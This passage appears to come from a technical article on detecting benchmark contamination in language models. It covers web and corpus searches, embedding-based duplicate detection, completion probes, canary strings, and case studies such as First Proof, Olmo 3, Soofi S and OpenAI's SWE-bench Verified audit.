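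The accuracy and other published statistics imply that the tool flagged 81 questions, of which 69 were online, and passed the other 148 as clean, although 54 of those were online too. The chance that a question was online was therefore 54% overall, 85% if the tool flagged it, and still 36% if the tool passed it. The true value of that last figure is probably higher, because the human searchers will have missed some copies too.

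The search caused most of the misses, and the judge, GPT-5, caused few. For 45 of the 123 questions that people had found, Google's automated service returned no results. Balepur and colleagues explain that it supplies only a subset of what the public search page shows. The judge added little, since flagging a question whenever Google returned any result was right 73% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5. They kept GPT-5 because it explains its decisions, which helps people check them. Searching by hand on several engines is therefore well worth the effort for a single important problem.

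They also compared the tool with exact matching, which flagged a question if its wording appeared anywhere in a large collection of training text. Across six collections, exact matching agreed with the human labels on only 52% to 56% of questions, about as often as a rule that flags everything. The published statistics imply that it flagged between 135 and 219 of the 229 questions, depending on the collection. This points to too many false matches, whereas they object to exact matching because it misses altered copies. A likely reason is that it searched for the question without its answer options, and a short question such as "Which is evidence of a chemical reaction?" can appear in many places unconnected with the benchmark. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the human labels record whether a question is on the web today, not whether it is in a particular collection.

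The team then ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of the 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online, 45% of MMLU and 38% of the science exam set ARC, but almost none of HellaSwag, whose items were generated by a model. Questions taken from real student exams were online more often than others, and many were on flashcard and tutoring sites.

A web match is a poor guide to whether a model relied on memory. If models had memorised the answers that were online, they should have done better on the flagged questions. Ten models averaged 85% on the flagged MMLU questions and 75% on the rest, but that gap could come from exposure or from easier questions being copied onto study sites more often. In eight of the 12 benchmarks, the models did slightly worse on the flagged questions, and removing those questions left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

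### "Unsolved" problems with published solutions

When the task is a research problem, the search is for an earlier solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Weil deleted the post after Bloom objected that it misrepresented what had happened. The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already contained one.

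The novelty claim had rested on Bloom not knowing of an earlier solution. He is an expert, but nobody can know the whole literature on a thousand problems, many of them obscure. A solution can also appear in a paper on another subject that uses different terminology and doesn't mention Erdős. GPT-5 did something useful by finding these papers, though finding a proof takes a different ability from producing one. Such searches are now a good way to test a novelty claim before making it.

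Mathematicians have since become more careful about recording earlier work. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions with no known earlier proof from those for which a later search found one, and it lists literature searches in their own category. An entry can move from the first group to the second if someone finds an earlier proof.

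A famous problem is less likely to have an overlooked solution, because specialists who have worked on it for decades have in effect been searching for one all that time. Nature reported in June 2026 that an OpenAI chatbot had solved one such problem, an 80-year-old Erdős problem, the month before. If only a few people have ever thought about a problem, finding no solution in the literature is much weaker evidence that none exists.

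### First Proof

Another approach is to use problems whose solutions exist but have not been published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten research questions from their own work. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The mathematicians kept the proofs encrypted for about a week, while anyone could try the questions on an AI system. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) states that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum.

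They had checked this partly by trying about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI over several weeks. They dropped a question if this revealed an earlier answer that its authors did not know about. They switched off the setting that lets the companies train on conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

The claim was wrong for at least one question. Martin Hairer's question was whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory keeps the same null sets when shifted by a smooth function. Hairer had already posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro quoted the note and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. The group's screening rule would not have excluded this note, because it covered only earlier answers that the authors did not know about.

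Two other questions were new as stated but close to published work. Tamara Kolda's question asks for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The best AI answer was correct and needed less computation than her own. She then searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec", which describes the technique rather than the problem, and found the main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited. Joe Kileel's question is a fourth-order version of a third-order theorem that he and two colleagues published in 2024, and he notes that a model that found and understood that paper would have a head start.

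These were the only two questions for which the best answer in the group's own tests was essentially correct as a whole. With only ten questions, that could be chance, but it suggests that closeness to published work made a question easier. Neither success looks like simple copying. The best answer to Kileel's question came from a run where the model was told not to search the web, and its proof differed from his. Kolda's problem required the model to recognise that a known idea applied. In both cases, the model solved a new problem with the help of published ideas, which is a narrower claim than the secrecy of the answers might suggest.

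The organisers tightened the screening for the second batch, in June 2026. They asked contributors to discuss their problems with AI systems only through a service that retained no data (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors tried each candidate problem on several models, with a 30-minute limit, to see whether a standard method or a nearby published proof would solve it. As a result, the organisers dropped two problems. One reduced immediately to a known result, and for the other a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. Each contributor also had to write down in advance what was new about the argument and how hard the problem was.

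The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves on the ten remaining problems, and expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems tended to do best when a problem had the same structure as a result already in the literature.

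Richard Schwartz's First Proof problem is the clearest case. He had recently settled a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. The problem is a variant that uses a different class of maps, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. In his advance statement, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who did not might need years. He also said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

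Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof. Several of the submitted solutions followed his wording line by line and reused his terms and even his letter labels, without citing him. A search for the problem's text would have found nothing, because the variant was new. The systems still had to identify the older proof as relevant and adapt it, which is real mathematical work. But without Schwartz's advance statement, an outsider might have taken the result as evidence that the systems could do in hours what had taken mathematicians decades.

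The fifth problem gives better evidence of generalisation. The task is to determine whether a random process described by a particular equation can have more than one stable long-run distribution. In an advance statement, Jonathan Mattingly named the two closest papers and explained why neither provides the tools for a proof. One system solved the problem using an approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. An unknown paper could still contain that approach, but a critic can see which papers Mattingly considered and look for one he missed.

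## Searching the training corpus for copies and rewordings

Searching the training corpus, the full body of text a model learned from, can show that the model trained on a copy of a test item, whereas a web search can show only that a copy was available. Deciding what counts as a copy is difficult. A corpus can run to trillions of tokens, so a program has to identify copies by a fixed rule, and a small change to the rule can make a clean benchmark look contaminated.

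### Matching runs of words

The usual method looks for n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words or tokens that appears in both the test item and the corpus. Here is an invented item, with the answer 42:

*A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?*

The program first converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation, so that a difference in either doesn't prevent a match. This leaves 23 words. It then lists every run of n consecutive words. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 runs, so this item has 11 runs of 13 words, or 16 runs of eight. The program looks up each run in an index of the corpus and applies a threshold, such as a single match or a minimum share of the item's words.

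If the search finds matches before the model is trained, the developer can delete those passages from the corpus. After training, the developer can only split the benchmark into "dirty" items, which have a match, and "clean" items, which don't, and compare the model's scores on the two groups.

Suppose the corpus contains this forum post: "Homework help! A baker sells 14 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in total?" The post and the item share a run of 17 words, which contains five runs of 13 words and ten runs of eight, so almost any rule would catch the match.

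Suppose the corpus also contains this version: "In the morning Rosa's bakery sold 14 loaves. It sold double that number after lunch. What was the day's total?" The numbers, the reasoning and the answer are the same, but the longest shared run is "in the morning". A rule that flagged shared runs of three words would catch this copy, along with every other document containing "in the morning".

### How the rules differ

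*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI checked GPT-3's training corpus for benchmark text. Before training, OpenAI searched the corpus for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, and deleted each one along with 200 characters on either side. A bug left some matches in the corpus, and retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI also checked the benchmarks afterwards. It marked as dirty any item that shared a run of words with the corpus, using a run length of 8 to 13 words depending on how long the benchmark's items were.

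For GPT-4, in 2023, OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits, picked three random 50-character strings from each item, and marked the item as dirty if any of them appeared in the training data. The bakery item has 90 characters, and the forum post shares the first 66. Of the 41 possible 50-character strings, 17 lie within the shared part. The chance that at least one of three random picks does so is

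1 − (24/41)³ ≈ 0.80

so this rule would pass an almost word-for-word copy as clean one time in five.

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that lie inside a run of eight tokens also found in the training corpus. If each word counts as one token, the forum post covers 17 of the item's 23 tokens, or 74%. For each benchmark, Meta chose the threshold at which the matches seemed to help its models most.

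| Model | Rule for a match | Forum post | Rosa's bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | One shared run of 8 to 13 words | Match | No match |
| GPT-4 | Any of three random 50-character strings | Match about 80% of the time | No match |
| Llama 3 | Share of tokens inside matching runs of eight | Match if the threshold is 74% or lower | No match |

Aaditya Singh and colleagues compared rules of this kind on 13 benchmarks and seven models in a 2024 paper, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. They reasoned that a good rule should pick out the items on which a model has an advantage, so the model's score should fall when those items are removed. Rules that required long runs of matching text, or ignored runs that were rare in the corpus, missed many items that had helped the models. The longest single match was a better guide than the total amount of matching text, and the best threshold varied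 with both the model and the benchmark. Singh and colleagues concluded that contamination may have had a much larger effect than developers had reported.

A statement such as "we found little overlap, and it made no difference" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to mark items as dirty. The test can also mislead. Removing the dirty items can lower a score because they were easier, and choosing the threshold that gives the largest fall will tend to exaggerate the effect. Meta's results for Llama 3 show that a large overlap can bring little advantage. Its rule marked 52% of the trivia benchmark Natural Questions as dirty, with almost no effect on the score. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, the rule marked 85% as dirty and the estimated gain was about 14 points, but that estimate depends on the remaining 15% of items being typical of the rest.

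### Who can run a search

Anyone can search the corpora of fully open models. Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024 by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, covers several of them, including the Pile and RedPajama. It stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to search. Searching a trillion positions takes only about 40 steps. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace takes an answer written by one of the institute's OLMo models and shows which parts appear word for word in the training data, which helps when a solution looks suspiciously polished. Neither tool can find a reworded copy.

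Only a closed model's developer and people it gives access to can search the training corpus. Anthropic has done so for the image benchmarks CharXiv and MMMU-Pro, but outsiders cannot repeat the search. They can search an open corpus built from the same public web archive as the model's. A match there makes it more likely that the model saw the task in training, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the task was new.

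### Searching by meaning

Rewording test items can hide them from an n-gram search while preserving most of the benefit a model gets from training on them. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2, with up to 13 billion parameters, on reworded test items that n-gram checks did not flag. The models reached scores comparable to GPT-4's on standard tests of knowledge, school mathematics and programming. But they had trained on concentrated test material, so the results are only weak evidence of how a few copies in an ordinary corpus would affect scores.

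Yang and colleagues also proposed a way to find such copies. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The two bakery problems should score high even though they share few phrases. But two bakery problems with different numbers and different answers should also score high, so a high score only identifies candidates. A person or a language model then has to read each candidate and decide whether it is the same task. Yang and colleagues used this method on two open training sets and found reworded or exact copies of 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

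### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues applied the same idea to far more data. They computed vectors for 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, sampled in proportion from each source, and for all the post-training data of its Instruct version. They compared these with the items of four benchmarks. For two programming benchmarks, MBPP and CodeForces (468 problems from the contest site of that name), they used a Gemini model to check whether each item's 100 closest matches were semantic duplicates of it.

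All the MBPP problems and 77.5% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. But for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems was the single closest match a duplicate. The embedding model therefore often ranks a real duplicate below texts that merely look similar, and a search that checks only the closest match will miss most duplicates.

The 77.5% could be too low or too high. The search left out 99% of the pretraining data, so it must have missed some duplicates. But the judge could also count a text as a duplicate if it contained only part of the task, or the task plus something more, and such a text may reveal less about the task than a full duplicate would. The team later checked 190 judgements by hand and found occasional errors on these partial matches. A second pass with a stronger model lowered the CodeForces figure only slightly, to 75.9%.

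About half of the puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark had leaked word for word into Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, including at least 70% of those with grids of four by four or larger. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles are the likely cause.

The leak plausibly raised the score, but this has not been established. If the leak caused the whole 4.5-point rise and helped only on the leaked half of the puzzles, accuracy on that half rose by about 9 points. But the score had risen by 10.4 points in the previous stage, whose data contained no ZebraLogic puzzles, so ordinary training could have produced the later rise too. Comparing the rise on leaked puzzles with the rise on unleaked puzzles of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

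Results like these also undermine the usual remedy of reporting a score on clean items only. MBPP has no clean items left. CodeForces has about 105, but these are probably harder than the benchmark as a whole, because the team later found that easier problems were more likely to have duplicates.

The computing required is no longer much of a reason to avoid searching by meaning. Eight H100 chips computed the vectors for this study in about two days. Covering all the pretraining data would take at most about a hundred times as much computing, which is little compared with what a large developer uses for training.

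### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To find out how such duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks, MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, in half. In MuSR, a program generates long murder mysteries from a hidden tree of facts. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct (gave it a short round of extra training) on copies or reworded versions of one half, with worked solutions written by another model, usually Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a second benchmark that they considered related.

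| Benchmark and training material | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, most heavily altered duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
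| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The MuSR result is the most informative. The training data contained nothing resembling its mysteries, so the unseen half was new to the model. Accuracy rose by about 21 points both on that half and on the half whose duplicates the model had studied, so seeing a version of the same mystery gave no extra benefit. The model had learned to solve this type of mystery, or perhaps to follow the reasoning style of the worked solutions, and it applied this to new ones. But it did not improve on True Detective, a different set of detective puzzles, so Spiesberger and colleagues call the gain shallow.

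The other two benchmarks give weaker evidence. About half the ZebraLogic puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so many of the puzzles the experiment treated as unseen were not new to the model. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic was the ARC Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and practice on logic grids is unlikely to help much with those. Many MBPP problems also already had duplicates in the training data. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model seems to have learned to program better, which is evidence that not all such gains are shallow. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their duplicates were varied enough to require some generalisation.

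### A more realistic dose

Training a model only on test duplicates is a poor simulation of training it on data that contains a few of them. The team therefore used MBPP to estimate a realistic proportion. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts for an MBPP problem were duplicates, which is 4 in 10,000 training texts for each problem. They then took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in one half of the benchmark.

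Olmo 3 scored 50.0% on MuSR after fine-tuning on the ordinary examples alone. With the duplicates mixed in, it scored 66.4% on the seen half and 54.4% on the unseen half. The 16.4-point gain on the seen half is large, but the 4.4-point gain on the unseen half could be luck, because that half has only 125 questions. Qwen3's score on the unseen half was slightly below that of the version trained without duplicates.

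The team later repeated the experiment with 20 attempts per question and added a third model, Qwen3.5. All three models gained between 9.9 and 11.4 points on the unseen half, compared with 13.2 to 16.9 on the seen half, so luck is now an unlikely explanation for the gain on unseen questions. In Olmo 3, the same quantity of exact copies brought no gain on the unseen half, possibly because models learn a method from varied rewordings but can more easily memorise identical copies. In the two Qwen models, however, exact copies worked about as well as rewordings.

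The dose is realistic for simple programming exercises, which thousands of people have written independently, but probably too high for a benchmark of unusual problems. Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, when a model has little time to forget, so controlled pretraining experiments are a better guide to how much an early leak matters.

### Translated copies

An English n-gram search will not find an Arabic translation of a question, though it may match stray numbers and names. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) tested whether training on such translations can still help a model on the English test. They fine-tuned four small models on English questions plus Arabic translations of 0%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the test items in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then gave the models the original English test.

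Scores rose in all four models as the amount of Arabic increased. Between no translations and a full set, Mistral 7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma 3 1B from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two methods that look for exposure in a model's responses to English text mostly failed to detect it.

The results for Mistral and Llama are strong evidence that something carried over between languages, though not necessarily the answers. The models that received more translations also got more practice at multiple-choice questions, and Abbas and colleagues did not train a comparison model on Arabic questions from outside the test. Gemma's scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its rise may be due more to learning to answer in the right format. Remembering a question is less useful on XQuAD, where the model gets a passage containing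 the answer. The effect there was inconsistent, and Mistral's score collapsed with the full set of translations.

It helps to translate the test items before searching the corpus or to use a multilingual embedding model.

### GPQA Diamond in the training data of Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and published its training mixture. Shortly afterwards, outsiders examining the data found reworded questions from GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. The consortium confirmed the finding and explained what had happened in a revised version of the model's report, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

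The questions were in QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Many benchmarks have a training split, which developers may train on, and a separate test split. GPQA has only test questions, but the hosting site Hugging Face labels them "train" by default. The consortium's program selected data by label, so it included the test questions. A full check found the same mistake for three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

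Nothing in the training run had looked suspicious. In the stage that included QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score climbed gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, a gain of about 22 questions out of 198. The model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and engineering part of MMLU in that stage. Droste and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell the curve of a slow leak from that of real improvement.

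A comparison with another model might have revealed it. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which the consortium used to measure the effect of its own training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S was originally 9.6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. The two models are almost level on similar tests of knowledge, with Soofi S 1.1 points ahead on the science part of MMLU and 0.2 behind on the harder MMLU-Pro. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so chance alone can easily produce a gap of 5 points, and a lead of 9.6 proves nothing by itself. But a large lead on one benchmark, without a similar lead on the benchmarks most like it, is a good reason to search the corpus for that benchmark.

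The consortium apologised and accepted that it should have checked what the label meant. It removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for every model in the comparison, and published a corrected dataset. It also withdrew a group of supposedly held-out benchmarks, because GPQA had been one of them. The rankings based on the averages did not change.

Participants in the project argued that the episode showed the value of openness, since outsiders could find the error only because the data were public. They are right, and a closed developer with the same bug might never have learned of it. The Decoder reports that they also said the affected text made up a tiny part of the corpus. This is less reassuring, because 198 questions are a tiny part of any modern corpus. Ellamind, a partner company, confirmed the model's general results on test data it had withheld from training, but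 this was not an independent check because Ellamind had helped build the model.

To prevent a repeat, the consortium now checks every dataset against a list of approved splits, based on each benchmark's original publication. This check addresses the actual cause. The consortium also screens the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with its tests. This screening may catch light rewordings that leave a long phrase intact, but it will miss thorough paraphrases and translations, such as a German version of an English test item.

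### Whether learning from a near-copy counts as generalisation

Even without the mistake, Soofi S would have trained on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Droste and colleagues note that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 use similar material, so this is common. Whether training on such material undermines a score depends partly on what one thinks a model should get credit for.

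One view is that a model that benefits from reworded copies is simply learning. Programmers often need to flatten a nested list, so the task appears many times in the training data and users will ask for it. A model that has seen the task in twenty forms and can produce a twenty-first is useful. It must also recognise that two differently worded problems are the same, which is a real ability, especially if one of them is in Arabic. Some researchers go further and say that developers should try to include every common task in the training data, which would make success on unfamiliar tasks matter less.

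Spiesberger and colleagues reply to this objection that developers who pursue that aim should say so, because readers take a reasoning benchmark as evidence of something broader. They also doubt that a model that fills in gaps between known examples, however well, would be as useful as one that can handle unfamiliar kinds of tasks. Some tasks will always be missing from the training data, and people may want help most with those.

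Part of the dispute can be settled by asking how common near-copies are outside the benchmark. Let f be the share of test items with a near-copy in the training data, and let h be the same share among the tasks that the claim is about. If accuracy depends only on whether a near-copy exists, the score is too high by

(f − h) × (p(seen) − p(unseen))

When h is zero, this is the formula for inflation given earlier. Suppose a model gets 80% of tasks right when it has seen a near-copy and 50% otherwise, and it has seen a near-copy of every test item. If it has also seen near-copies of 90% of users' everyday Python requests, the benchmark overstates its accuracy on those requests by only 3 points. If it has seen near-copies of only 10% of the science questions that matter to a researcher, the benchmark overstates its accuracy on those questions by 27 points.

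So on either view, the MBPP duplicates do little to weaken the claim that a model is good at routine programming. The GPQA rewordings are a more serious problem. Experts wrote those questions for the benchmark, and the copies in QA-base came from the benchmark itself, so they gave the model an advantage on GPQA that it didn't have on other science questions. Even someone who counts learning from near-copies as generalisation should reject Soofi S's original GPQA score and any ranking that relied on it.

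The disagreement matters most for claims about reasoning and progress. If learning from near-copies counts in full, a rising score on CodeForces simply means that models are getting better at contest problems; otherwise, some of the rise may only mean that training data now cover more of the test. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect this has happened, since training corpora have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, but they searched the data of only one model family, which cannot show a trend. A direct test would be to run the same search on the corpora of successive open models and compare the growth in duplicates with the growth in scores.

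## Getting a model to recite test items

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training corpus, but they can run a completion probe, in which they give the model part of a test item, or only its identifier, and ask for the rest. If the reply contains details that nobody could infer from the prompt, the model almost certainly trained on the item or on something very close to it.

A match is stronger evidence that a model has seen a test item when the matching details are hard to guess. Suppose a tester gives a model the bakery problem from the previous section up to "twice as many in the afternoon". Almost any model will continue with a question about the day's total, because such problems usually end that way, so a match is weak evidence. But if the tester gives only the benchmark's name and an item number, and the model replies with a baker, 14 loaves and twice as many in the afternoon,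 guessing is not a plausible explanation.

### Guided prompts and hidden answer options

In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the opening of an item and asked for the rest, using a guided prompt that named the dataset and a general prompt that did not. One item came from WNLI, a set of sentence pairs about what a pronoun refers to. In the first half of the pair, a dog chases a cat up a tree, followed by "It waited at the top." With the guided prompt, GPT-4 supplied the missing second half exactly: "The cat waited at the top." With the general prompt, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

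Golchin and Surdeanu go too far in arguing that only contamination can explain an improvement from naming the dataset, because a model can also use the name to infer what form the answer takes. The second sentence of a WNLI pair typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. A model that had only read a description of WNLI could therefore have produced the sentence about the cat.

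"Time Travel in LLMs" tested ten random items from each part of a dataset and counted the whole part as leaked if the model reproduced one item exactly or two almost exactly. By this rule, GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from three of seven datasets. To check the rule, the study gave GPT-3.5 extra training on parts of three datasets that it had shown no sign of knowing. GPT-3.5 then reproduced at least one item from each, so this method can detect recent, deliberate exposure.

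The method's reported accuracy of 92% to 100% is less informative. It measures how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, agreed with two experts who applied the same rule to the same completions. Nobody compared the verdicts with the training data. Ten items is also a small sample: if a model can recite 5% of a test set, ten random items will include none of those 60% of the time. (Other researchers later found that Qwen models could complete mathematics questions from partial text.)

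*Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that hides one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in, a detail that reasoning would not supply. One MMLU question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT supplied the hidden wrong option, "Drug traffickers". After Deng and colleagues removed questions with formulaic or similar options, ChatGPT still gave the exact missing text for 52% of the MMLU questions and GPT-4 for 57%. On HellaSwag the rates were 0% and 2%.

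These results are suggestive, but the study does not establish how often an unexposed model would guess the same options, and "drug traffickers" is a fairly natural choice. Llama 2 matched none of the MMLU options, but most of the open models tended to give the correct answer when asked for a wrong one, so low scores may only show that the models could not follow the instruction.

A weak baseline can make a probe look far more powerful than it is. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) reports that six models showed signs of memorisation on an average of 72.5% of 513 MMLU questions. It flagged a question if the model matched at least half of a hidden wrong option or correctly filled in one blanked-out word of the question. The baseline for the blanked-out word was the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, which is too low because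 context often gives the word away. In Deng and colleagues' own example, "Where did [MASK] cookies originate?", "fortune" is an obvious guess. Models reproduced the hidden option exactly for only 14.2% of questions.

DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a scoring error. The model filled in none of the blanked words, while the other five models filled in at least half. It also got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right, close to guessing on a four-option test. Reddy and Karmakar see a "distributed memorization signature", but their program more likely misread the model's replies.

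New questions provide a better baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same test on newly generated questions about finance and machine learning. Three models guessed far fewer hidden options on these questions than on existing benchmarks. The gap suggests that the models had seen the existing benchmarks, although the wrong options in the new questions may also be harder to guess.

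### Canary strings

A model can't guess a canary string, because the string is long and random. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce the BIG-bench string before more recent models did. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, because Gemini can recite the string. However, Google filters its training data for the text of benchmark questions, not for the string, so a blog post containing the string but no questions would pass the filter.

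Reciting the tasks themselves is much stronger evidence that a model saw them in training. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a report that GPT-4's base model reproduced large pieces of code from four of 19 BIG-bench tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original developers' fix, known as the gold patch, is public. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept the best.

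In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, contamination and flawed tasks, based on separate investigations.

The first sign of contamination came from OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the web framework used in the task, might have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django's release notes describe the change, so the model could have learned the answer without seeing the benchmark.

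The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. But OpenAI describes only one of the 31, so we don't know how many GPT-5.2 solved from memory.

OpenAI then built an automated probe and ran it on every task in the benchmark:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests.
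2. It questioned three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per task. It could change its instructions and questions, and even write the opening words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 could use the earlier turns to adjust its approach.
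4. For each "strong" case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much.
5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

The clearest published example is from Gemini. GPT-5 gave it the identifier django__django-11099 and asked for the task description and the fix, without saying what either was about. Gemini replied that Django's username check allowed a line break at the end of a name. It named the right file and the two places to change, with the correct line numbers, and gave the old and new patterns:

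- old: `^[\w.@+-]+$`
- new: `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`

In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end. The fix can't be inferred from the identifier, so it must have been in Gemini's training data. The identifier includes the number of the original code change on GitHub, so Gemini may have learned the fix from there rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

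The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2-Chat a hint that the task was to avoid a database query when a username is missing. GPT-5.2-Chat responded with a check that returns early if the username or password is missing, worded exactly as in the gold patch. But much of the solution follows from the hint, and OpenAI is wrong to call the answer the exact gold patch, because GPT-5.2-Chat put the check at the top of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its version would break some logins.

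Claude Opus 4.5 recited a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. OpenAI counts this as recall of the fix, but the gold patch deletes those lines. The lines were already in Astropy's public code before the fix, and a model taking the test can read them in the files it is given. Claude had evidently memorised part of Astropy, but the recitation does not show that it had seen the fix.

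OpenAI does not report a contamination rate for the whole benchmark, the number of tasks rated "strong" for each model, the number of ratings the second judge rejected, or scores that exclude the affected tasks. It states that models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but it publishes no comparison of success rates. The audit therefore shows that some tasks leaked, but not how much this inflated any model's score.

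*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more gradual probe of the same benchmark. Human experts split each task description into pieces and revealed them from most general to most specific, without showing the model any code. The study separates cases where a model only names the right file or function from cases where it recalls the logic of the fix, or actual lines of the fix or the tests. Naming the right file is the weakest evidence of exposure.

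A model can often infer from a bug report which file needs fixing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a finding that models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on projects outside it. Exposure to the benchmark may explain some of that difference, but the 53% suggests that models can get most of their correct answers without remembering the benchmark.

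### Flawed tasks and the replacement benchmark

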